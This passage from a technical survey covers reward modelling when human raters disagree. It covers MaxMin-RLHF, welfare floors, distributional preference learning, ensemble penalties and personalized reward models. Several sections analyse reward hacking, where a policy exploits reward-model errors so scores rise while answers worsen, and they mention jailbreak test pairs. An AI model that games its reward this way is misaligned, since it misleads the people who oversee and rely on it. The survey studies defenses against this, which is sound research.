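A policy that does badly by 1 percent of raters leaves those people worse off. In Liu and colleagues' set, by contrast, only one function is the true reward, so a policy that does badly under 1 percent of the functions may do no harm.

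The abstract set still has the advantage of not depending on who took part. An observed set doesn't cover users who never rated anything, and its rewards may be wrong for responses unlike any the raters saw, which are the responses that hard training tends to produce.

### Three ways to leave raters worse off

Raters can lose for quite different reasons. The example from Aouad and colleagues, in which 70 percent of users gain 1 from a response and 30 percent lose M, makes it possible to separate them. Assume that the alternative response is worth 0 to everyone and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model. The response then wins this share of comparisons:

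0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−M).

This is more than half for any M, so the pooled reward always favors the response. The first two columns below differ only in M. In the third, the policy has found a response that every rater scores 1 point below the alternative, but the reward model mistakenly scores 2 points above it.

| | Misestimated average (M = 3) | Conflict (M = 2) | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
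| Effect on 70% of users | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Effect on 30% of users | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Win rate the reward model predicts | 52.6% | 54.8% | 88.1% |
| Actual win rate | 52.6% | 54.8% | 26.9% |
| Average utility | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Share worse off | 30% | 30% | 100% |

When M is 3, the reward model correctly predicts what people will choose, but higher scores correspond to lower average utility. If average utility is the true reward, training on the pooled reward therefore leads to reward hacking. To avoid this, a developer would need a better estimate of average utility.

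When M is 2, the average reward rises, but 30 percent of users still lose 2 each. A developer who knew everyone's reward perfectly and maximized the average would make the same choice.

This is arguably hacking, because the score went up while the answers got worse by the standard of raters whose judgments helped produce it. Those raters have no reason to care that the average improved, and they may not accept the comparison between their loss and other people's gains on which the average depends.

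The argument against calling this reward hacking is that the policy hasn't exploited any mistake. People want incompatible things, and any policy that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint some of them. If every such compromise counted as a hack, the term would no longer single out problems that a better reward model could fix. It is probably clearer to call this a conflict and report it separately, although the loss to the people it disappoints is just as real.

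Most of the literature on reward hacking describes responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model. Such a response is bad by all three standards, whether we use a shared standard, the average of the raters' rewards or any individual rater's reward. The usual defenses are a stronger KL penalty and new comparisons that cover the overrated responses.

The table also shows which measurements can distinguish these cases. Developers often test a trained model by asking new raters to compare its responses with those of the reference policy. This test would catch the flawed reward model, because the response would win only 27 percent of the time, but it would miss the other two failures, because the response wins most comparisons. The share worse off would reveal both of those failures, but it is 30 percent in both cases, so we also need the average to tell them apart.

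### Maximizing the lowest reward

If the problem is conflict, developers have to change what training maximizes or give different people different answers. An early proposal of the first kind came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They wanted a single policy that does as well as possible for whichever group of raters it serves worst:

maximize over π: min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

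where r_u is the reward of group u.

The method first groups the raters. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the model under which her recorded choices are most probable. It then refits each model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of who made each comparison. Each round of training then finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

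Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, to generate movie reviews. In the simulated data, 80 percent of raters wanted positive reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case, though, because the two groups' wishes hardly conflict.

For a larger model, Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6 percent of the time and the minority's only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original model, judging by each group's preferences. On one dataset, the results were:

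| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The minority's win rate of 45 percent in the last row suggests that it was slightly worse off than before training, but the test used only 50 prompts, so the result could easily be chance. Chakraborty and colleagues apparently trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, which makes the second row the fairest comparison. In that row, the method gained 8 points for one group and 1.5 for the other.

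Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group gets smaller. They measured the shortfall from the best policy for that group alone. A group can be far from that policy and still be better off than under the reference policy, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone is made worse off.

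MaxMin-RLHF doesn't prevent such losses either, because it maximizes the lowest reward rather than the lowest gain. In the college example, leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone, while mentioning it is worth −1 to high-income users and 10 to low-income users. Without a KL penalty, a model trained this way would never mention the grant, because any mention would push high-income users below 0. Low-income users would then lose as much as they do under pooled training. The result also depends on where each group's zero is, which is Shirali and colleagues' objection to such rules.

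We could fix both problems by maximizing the lowest gain over the reference policy:

maximize over π: min_i [J_i(π) − J_i(π_ref)].

The reference policy gives every rater a gain of 0, so the best policy can't leave any rater below that. This version still optimizes only for the rater who gains least, even if she can gain very little.

### Welfare floors

A less extreme approach is to maximize the average but forbid large losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out the theory of such welfare floors for models that repeatedly choose between two options. Each option has a list of features, and rater n's utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ_n. For a choice z, let α_z be the difference between the two options' features and p_z the probability that the model picks the first option. They summarize the whole model by its impact,

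ψ = E_z[α_z · (p_z − ½)],

and show that rater n's welfare is simply θ_n · ψ. Zero means that she does as well as if the model chose at random.

Welfare is now linear in ψ, and the impacts that a model can achieve form a convex set. Maximizing weighted average welfare while keeping every rater at or above a floor b_n is therefore a standard problem:

maximize Σ w_n θ_n · ψ, subject to θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for every n.

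Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the solution also maximizes an average without floors, but with different weights. If rater n ends up exactly at her floor, her weight can rise from w_n to w_n + η_n. Raters above their floors keep their original weights.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose that 70 percent of raters are in group A and 30 percent in group B, and that the model faces two questions. On the first question, one answer is worth 1 more than the other to group A and 2 less to group B. On the second, one answer is worth 0.9 less to group A and 2 more to group B. The table gives each group's total over both questions, compared with choosing at random:

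| Floor for group B | Answer that group B prefers | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither question | +0.95 | −2 | +0.065 |
| 0 | Second question only | +0.05 | 0 | +0.035 |
| 2 | Both questions | −0.95 | +2 | −0.065 |

Without a floor, the model picks the answer group A prefers on both questions. A floor of 0 makes it switch on the second question, where group A gives up slightly less than on the first for the same benefit to group B. Raising group B's weight from 0.30 to 0.32, while leaving group A's at 0.70, would produce the same policy without a floor.

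Protecting a group reduces average utility more steeply as the floor rises. Moving group B from −2 to 0 lowers average utility by 0.015 per unit, and moving it from 0 to 2 lowers it by 0.05 per unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in general, raising the floors never increases total welfare, and each further step reduces it by at least as much as the one before.

They suggest several floors, including 0, which keeps everyone at least as well off as under a random model. Another limits each rater's loss to a fixed fraction of the most she could have gained. Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the max-min solution, which in the example is about 0.033 for both groups. Among the policies that reach this level, the method then picks the one with the highest weighted average, so that other raters can still gain when the worst-off rater can't.

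None of these is the baseline used for reward hacking, which is the reference policy. To use that baseline, we can set each floor to θ_n · ψ_ref, where ψ_ref is the reference policy's impact. The reference policy meets all of these floors, so there is always a solution, and nobody ends up worse off than before training.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are. It assumes that utilities are linear in features the developer has chosen, and that the developer knows which questions the model will face. If the features leave out something a rater cares about, she can fall below her floor without anyone noticing.

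### Objections to protecting every rater

A floor for every rater gives each of them a veto. Strict floors can rule out a change that would give 999 people a gain of 1 and one person a loss of 0.01. They can also rule out a change that harms nobody. Suppose that all 1,000 raters truly gain 1, and that the developer estimates each gain with a standard error of 0.5. About 23 raters will appear to lose, so strict floors can block the change. MaxMin-RLHF is even more sensitive to these errors, because the group with the lowest estimated reward determines each round of training.

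Developers could set floors for groups instead of individuals, as Wojtowicz and colleagues allow, which would average out much of the noise. But a group's average can rise while some of its members lose, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Allowing each rater a small loss is probably better, since it removes the veto and still prevents large losses. It also makes sense to set floors only for judgments that stay the same when the rater sees the question again.

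Some stable preferences don't deserve protection. A rater who wants instructions for poisoning someone is worse off, by her own standard, when training teaches the model to refuse. Anyone who treats every rater's reward as a true reward has to accept her complaint or explain why her reward doesn't count, and that explanation has to rest on something other than the raters' rewards.

Scales are less of a problem for floors than for the average or for MaxMin-RLHF. Multiplying a rater's utilities by ten doesn't change whether she is above a floor set at 0, at the reference policy's level, or at a fraction of her own best outcome. The scales still affect what the method maximizes once everyone is above the floor.

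The most serious objection is that a floor protecting some people can leave others worse off than they would be without it. Suppose again that the reference policy mentions the Pell Grant half the time. Mentioning it more often makes high-income users worse off, and mentioning it less often makes low-income users worse off. With floors at the reference policy's level, the chatbot has to keep mentioning it exactly half the time, even though mentioning it every time would raise the average. These floors protect whoever the reference policy already serves well, including people with very little at stake.

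This is less of a problem when training covers many topics at once. If the chatbot always mentioned the grant and also gave high-income users something they wanted more on a different question, both groups could gain. If the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, some change always benefits every rater, unless a weighted average of their rewards is the same for all responses to each prompt. On the grant question alone, weighting high-income users ten times as heavily as low-income users produces such an average, since 10 × (−1) + 1 × 10 = 0. Over thousands of different prompts, such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though the gain available to everyone may be small.

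Somebody also has to choose the floors. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar complaint about constraints in general, saying that they only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Wojtowicz and colleagues agree that whoever sets the floors gains power over the outcome. They reply that ordinary RLHF also distributes harm among people, through the choice of who labels the data, and that floors at least let others see and dispute the decision.

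## Predicting a distribution of scores instead of one

MaxMin-RLHF needs a record of who made each comparison, and floors for individual raters also need enough comparisons from each of them. Many datasets provide neither. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem, needs only the pooled comparisons. The reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response to represent how utility varies with the hidden context. A response that everyone finds fairly good can have the same average score as one that half of raters love and half hate, but with a much smaller spread.

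### How comparisons reveal a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. The mean-and-variance model gives each response a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and treats its utility as normally distributed. The predicted chance that a beats b is the chance that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds a random draw from b's:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

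where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The loss for a comparison that a won is −log of this probability. If a's mean is 1 point above b's and both standard deviations are 1, a should win 76 percent of the time. If a's standard deviation is 3 instead, it should win only 62 percent of the time.

The categorical model doesn't assume a normal distribution. It uses n evenly spaced utility values u₁ to uₙ (ten in the experiments) and gives each response a probability p(uᵢ | a) for each value. The loss for a comparison that a won is

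−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · O(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where O is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, 0 if it is smaller, and one half if they are equal. This model can represent two opposed camps by putting half of a response's probability near the top of the scale and half near the bottom.

Raters don't report a spread, so the only evidence for it is how a response's win rate changes with its opponent. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulated data, hidden context matters only for responses numbered 0.8 or higher, whose utility is either twice their number or zero. A response at 0.9 wins half of its comparisons with a response at 0.1 and half with a response at 0.7. A very wide distribution for the response at 0.9 can explain both results, but a single score can't, because the response at 0.7 always beats the one at 0.1. The DPL models that the researchers trained on these data correctly predicted high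 variance above 0.8.

Both versions draw the two utilities independently, as if different raters had judged the two responses. The same rater judges both, so this assumption can distort the estimate. Suppose half of raters value a poem at 10 and half at 1, and everyone values the same poem with a typo 1 point less. Every rater prefers the clean poem. But independent draws from the two correct distributions would favor it only 75 percent of the time, because a draw of 1 for the clean poem loses to a draw of 9 for the poem with the typo. To fit the data, the model has to shrink the spread of its distributions, so it understates how much people disagree about the poem.

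### How much the visible text explains

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of hidden context with a version of the r² statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The first variance measures how much mean scores differ between responses, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within each response's distribution. If r² is 1, the reward model's input text fully determines the utility. The quantity 1 − r² is the share of the variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

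They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using reward models built from Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They combined the two sets to hide which criterion each comparison used, but a reward model could still infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke harmful behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, which made the conflict sharper than in the original data.

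The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness set, 0.77 on the harmlessness set and 0.53 on the combined set. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the combined set, so they detected that something was missing from that data without having any information about what it was.

The r² values are hard to interpret because the two models give different values for the same data. Part of the difference may come from a term in the categorical model's training that rewards spread-out distributions. A low r² also doesn't show which kind of hidden context is present, because careless mistakes and conflicting criteria both widen the distributions. r² is most useful for comparing datasets using the same type of model.

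### Choosing by the worst plausible score

A predicted distribution also lets developers rank responses cautiously, by a low quantile instead of the mean. They can use the 0.01 quantile, for example, which is the score that a response falls below only 1 percent of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then has a quantile of −2.5, and one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a quantile of −0.7, so the second ranks higher despite its lower mean.

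Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Many work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

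| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
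| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best DPL result reduced failures from the standard model's 47 pairs to 25, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points. All of the improvement came from ranking responses by a quantile of their predicted scores. When responses were ranked by their mean scores instead, both DPL models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did.

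The method suits jailbreaks because developers want a harmful response rejected even if it is helpful, and a low quantile reflects the criterion on which a response scores worst. But a refusal also scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, since it is safe but unhelpful. The method favors the refusal only if the harmful response has the lower score at that quantile, which was not the case in 25 pairs.

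These experiments tested reward models on existing responses but didn't train a chatbot against the quantile, which would have been a harder test. Later researchers have optimized policies against low quantiles of a learned reward distribution, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A DPL spread is different from uncertainty about whether the reward model is right. Uncertainty that comes from having too little data shrinks as the data grow, but the spread should remain. If 80 percent of users prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, a million more comparisons won't change that.

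Developers usually measure this second kind with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. The models should give similar scores where the training data determine the answer and different scores where they are extrapolating. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* that reward models trained independently on the same preference data can disagree substantially.

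One measure can be high when the other is low. With enough comparisons about the Pell Grant, every model in an ensemble would learn that a response mentioning it wins 20 percent of the time, so the models' predictions would match even though the question divides users. On a question about an obscure programming language, the predictions might differ because few comparisons covered it, even though every rater would choose the same answer.

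Penalizing ensemble disagreement is a natural defense against reward hacking, since a policy trained for high scores tends to produce responses that one model in the ensemble overrates. Banerjee and colleagues proved that adding a variance-based penalty to policy training lowers the risk that the resulting policy is worse than the default.

Three common ways to combine an ensemble's scores are to take their average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues showed that all three are special cases or approximations of a single formula. Suppose an adversary may replace the predicted distribution of rewards r with a worse one but pays a price for moving away from it, which they measure with KL divergence. The worst case is then worth

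−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where a smaller β gives the adversary more freedom. For simplicity, they use the same β as in the KL penalty on the policy.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −3, for an average of 0.2. The formula gives 0.06 when β is 10, −1.46 when β is 1 and −2.84 when β is 0.1. It approaches the average as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. For a normal distribution, it exactly equals the variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty can be far too low. With these ten scores and β at 0.1, it gives −12.6, though the lowest score is −3.

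Hahami and colleagues caution that the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects the reward model's own uncertainty. With an ensemble, the penalty guards against errors in the estimated reward. A developer could put a DPL spread into the same formula, but if the DPL model has learned the raters' utilities correctly, there are no such errors, and the penalty gives up some average utility to avoid responses that divide people.

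### Reward models trained on individual votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues had to infer disagreement from single comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had several people's votes on each pair, so they could train reward models to predict the distribution of those votes. They attributed most disagreements to style and ambiguous prompts.

Unlike DPL, their mean-variance model allows the utilities of two responses to be correlated, and assumes a higher correlation when more raters call the pair a tie. It also uses the strength of each preference, which DPL does not. The model predicts a tie if the utilities differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. Training fits the predicted share of each kind of vote to the actual share. For HelpSteer2, where raters had scored each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues also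 trained a classification model that predicts the share of raters giving each score.

They used AUROC to test whether the models could pick out contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
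| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry model did slightly worse than guessing at spotting contested pairs, because a small gap between its scores did not indicate that raters disagreed. Models trained with the original DPL loss did only slightly better than guessing, and they were much less accurate at predicting which response raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues' own models predicted preferences as accurately as standard ones, or nearly so, and were better at finding disagreement. Given one contested pair and one uncontested pair, the best of them would still rate the uncontested pair as more contested about 35 percent of the time. That is accurate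 enough to help a person decide which examples to look at, but a policy trained to avoid predicted disagreement would often avoid the wrong responses.

Zhang and colleagues used the classification model to rank prompts by divisiveness in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbot responses. They read the top 50. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. A chatbot that consistently refused such requests would have lost points for it.

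### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) identified a basic problem with models like the mean-and-variance version of DPL. Comparisons don't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, as in a Bradley–Terry model. So does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a predicted win rate of 76 percent, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

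Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which record whether a response's utility reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁.

Two thresholds are enough to solve for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response reaches the lower one 84 percent of the time and the higher one 50 percent of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. If the response reached the lower threshold 98 percent of the time instead, z₁ would be about 2 and the standard deviation about 1, with the same mean.

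Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model avoids half of the problem because its cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale, but they don't fix the zero point.

How much the missing scale matters depends on how developers use the model. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which response has the highest mean or the highest 0.01 quantile, so it doesn't affect the jailbreak results. But it multiplies the variance by 100 and the mean only by ten, so it can change a ranking that penalizes variance, for example by σ²/(2β). Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the shift and scale could also differ between prompts, which would change r² without changing any predicted choice.

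Adding the labels improved Fang and colleagues' reward models on some benchmarks but not all. When they trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7 percent for a Bradley–Terry model to 80.4 percent for one version of the anchored model. On PPE-P, it fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.2 percent.

The anchor labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges, and the baselines had no access to them. The anchored models may have done better simply because they learned to score responses as the labeling models do. Fixing the scale is probably not the main reason for the gain, since the scale doesn't affect which response has the higher mean.

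The source of the labels also affects what the spread means. The theory requires the probability that a response reaches each threshold as hidden context varies, but each response had only one pair of labels, both taken from one judge's score. The fitted spread may therefore partly measure how hard the judge's score is to predict. Only the pairwise votes contain any evidence of disagreement between people.

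Fang and colleagues did train policies, optimizing a small language model against each reward model and scoring its responses with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the true reward. Policies trained on the anchored models maintained their scores throughout training, while the scores of those trained on the ordinary Gaussian model fell quickly because of reward hacking. Predicting a spread therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. In a separate test, they generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the anchored model ranked highest. Ranking by lower quantiles gave better results. Because the true reward was a single function, these results are evidence that caution protects against errors in the reward model, but they don't show whether caution would leave fewer raters worse off.

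### Penalizing disagreement during policy training

Developers can also act on disagreement without predicting a distribution. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives contested comparisons less weight in direct preference optimization. The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer and estimates how reliably each rater finds it. It then weights the comparison by how strongly the reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the comparison gets about 58 percent of the weight of a unanimous one.

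With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MultiPref, the method raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Most of the gain came from re-estimating which response was better and dropping the pairs that came out tied. The share of ties rose from 12 to 29 percent. Reducing the weight of contested comparisons without re-estimating and dropping ties gave a win rate of 42.5 percent, slightly below the baseline.

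Assuming one true answer is a serious problem if raters want different things. A rater with stable minority preferences looks unreliable. If she nearly always wants the opposite of what the others do, the method learns to treat her vote for one response as evidence that the other response is better.

*SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead gives contested examples more influence during training, so that the model learns how people's answers vary. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) provides some evidence against discarding disagreement. It compared five ways of handling disagreement when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 relative to a control model, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only ratings with full consensus. The full-consensus reduction may have been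 smaller partly because less data remained.

A few methods penalize disagreement directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward for an action when an ensemble's value estimates for it differ or when raters disagree about it. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent, but the tests used simple grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial raters. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged, generates several candidate responses, and chooses among them using a penalty like Hahami and colleagues' formula. Zou, Chen and colleagues report less disagreement and fewer very bad outcomes, with competitive average quality. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies similar caution to games between policies, such as the one in Nash learning, by replacing the expected payoff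 with a measure of risk.

### What caution protects against

Risk aversion works best when a response is very bad for some people and only slightly better for everyone else. Suppose 90 percent of raters gain 1 from a crude joke and 10 percent lose 5. The average is +0.4, so a policy that maximizes the average tells the joke. The 0.01 quantile is −5, so a policy that maximizes that quantile doesn't tell it. This protects the people the joke would hurt, even though the spread of scores alone can't identify them.

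The same rule can block responses that do almost no harm. Suppose half of raters value a playful answer at 10 and half at 4, while everyone values a plain answer at 4.5. The plain answer has the higher 0.01 quantile, so the rule selects it, even though half the raters value it 5.5 points less than the playful answer and the other half only 0.5 points more. Many disagreements about chatbot responses are about length, format and taste, so this could happen a lot, and a policy trained this way might become bland.

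A model that assumes a normal distribution can reject a response that nobody dislikes. If half of raters value an answer at 10 and half at 2, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so the estimated 0.01 quantile is −3.3. An alternative that everyone values at 2 has a quantile of 2 and ranks higher, even though no rater prefers it. The high values increase the standard deviation, which lowers the estimated quantile. A categorical model with enough values would avoid this mistake.

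Shirali and colleagues object that the result of maximizing the lowest reward depends on where each rater's zero is. The same is true of low quantiles. In the college example, if leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone, the 0.01 quantile for mentioning it is −1, and a cautious policy leaves it out. If mentioning it is worth 0 to everyone instead, the 0.01 quantile for leaving it out is −10, and a cautious policy mentions it. Measuring gains over the reference policy would again fix this, but it requires comparing two responses for the same rater, and DPL predicts each response's distribution separately.

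Caution also doesn't help when all raters miss the same flaw. If they all overrate confident answers, the predicted scores for a confident wrong answer can be high and close together, and the 0.01 quantile will then be high too. Singha's method explicitly assumes that this doesn't happen, because it treats the amount of disagreement as a limit on the likely size of an error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved a general version of this limit for ensembles of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. We can write each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error. If we raise the true quality by some amount and lower every judge's error by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. So nothing computed from the scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. The same argument applies to human raters if they are all trying to report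 one true quality.

In Afrin and Shihab's test on math problems, choosing the one of 32 candidate answers with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time. Ranking the answers by their lowest score, or penalizing disagreement, gave 10.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was weak because the small model that wrote the candidates solved only about 3 percent of the problems per attempt. But the researchers could check the answers against known solutions, and detecting an error that all the judges share requires that kind of outside evidence.

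## Recovering the hidden context and fitting responses to the person

The methods covered so far mostly train one policy that treats every user alike, so raters who want different things get the same answers. If the college-admissions chatbot were told which users came from low-income families, it could mention the Pell Grant only to them. With the earlier numbers, average utility would be 2, compared with 1.2 if the chatbot always mentioned the grant and 0 if it never did. Nobody would be worse off than under a reference policy that mentions it half the time.

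On this view, there seem to be many true rewards only because the reward model lacks information about who is asking. Learning the context narrows them down, ideally to the one that applies to that user.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the argument precise. Suppose user h prefers the first of two responses with probability p_h. The best single choice for everyone satisfies a share max(E[p_h], 1 − E[p_h]) of users, while choosing after learning who the user is satisfies E[max(p_h, 1 − p_h)], which is never smaller. If 51 percent of users always want one response and 49 percent always want the other, the share rises from 51 to 100 percent. If every user picks the first response 51 percent of the time, the share stays at 51 percent. The benefit depends on how much users differ from one another, which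 can't be determined from an even split in the votes.

### Inferring a person's reward from her comparisons

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarizes each rater as a short list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, reads several of her comparisons and outputs a probability distribution q over possible values of z. A second network takes a response and a value of z and outputs a reward. Training has them predict another comparison by the same rater, by maximizing

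E[log σ(r(y_w, z) − r(y_l, z))] − KL(q ‖ p),

where z is drawn from q, and p is a fixed starting distribution. The KL term discourages the encoder from storing more about the rater than it needs. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but not her name, age or income.

Comparisons don't determine a reward's scale, so different values of z can produce rewards of very different sizes, which makes it hard to train one policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the predicted chance that this user would prefer the response to others in the data. This score is a Borda count for one person, so it still flattens that person's strong preferences, but other people's preferences no longer count against theirs.

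In one test, one simulated user cared only about helpfulness and another only about honesty. With this method, a Llama-2-7B reward model predicted their choices 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for a pooled model and 49.5 percent for DPL. But the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so a model that didn't know the user could hardly do better than chance. They say they used synthetic data because no large, realistic dataset of this kind existed.

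Barreto and colleagues use a simpler model. They assume that everyone judges responses by the same features φ(x, y) but weights them differently, so that

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Training fits the features and the raters' weights together, and nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the features stay fixed, and ordinary logistic regression can estimate her weights from few examples.

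They also proved a bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error across the population. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the same raters provide more comparisons. A dataset dominated by a few raters, as Anthropic's once was, is therefore a poor basis for learning what everyone else cares about.

To test the method, the researchers defined 13 features, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. Given 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted their other choices about 70 percent of the time. Two language models from 2024 did no better than chance when given the same 10 comparisons in a prompt. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each user did not improve it, which suggests that pooled training can discard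 the features on which people differ.

### Putting the context into words

A reward model can also take the context as text, such as "explain this to a five-year-old" or a description of the user. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the error of such a model into two parts. Let Δ_c be the true difference in utility between two responses in the true context c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of it, and let ĉ be the context that the model infers. Then

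|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error in judging the responses when the context is known, and the second is the error added by inferring the wrong context. Suppose mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 to a student, and the model would estimate 8 if it were told that her family has a low income. If it infers that she is a high-income user, it estimates −1. The judging error is 2, and the wrong inference adds 9. The wrong inference would add no error on a question where low-income and high-income users want the same answer.

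Pitis and colleagues measured both parts with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo chose between responses as each user would, and their reward model then tried to predict those choices:

| What the reward model was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No profile | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
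| The true profile | 80.3% |

With 32 comparisons, imperfect inference of the profile added only about 4 percentage points of error. The model made the other 20 points of error even with the true profile. Judging in context was therefore the larger problem here, though a real person's circumstances may be harder to infer than a profile written by a language model.

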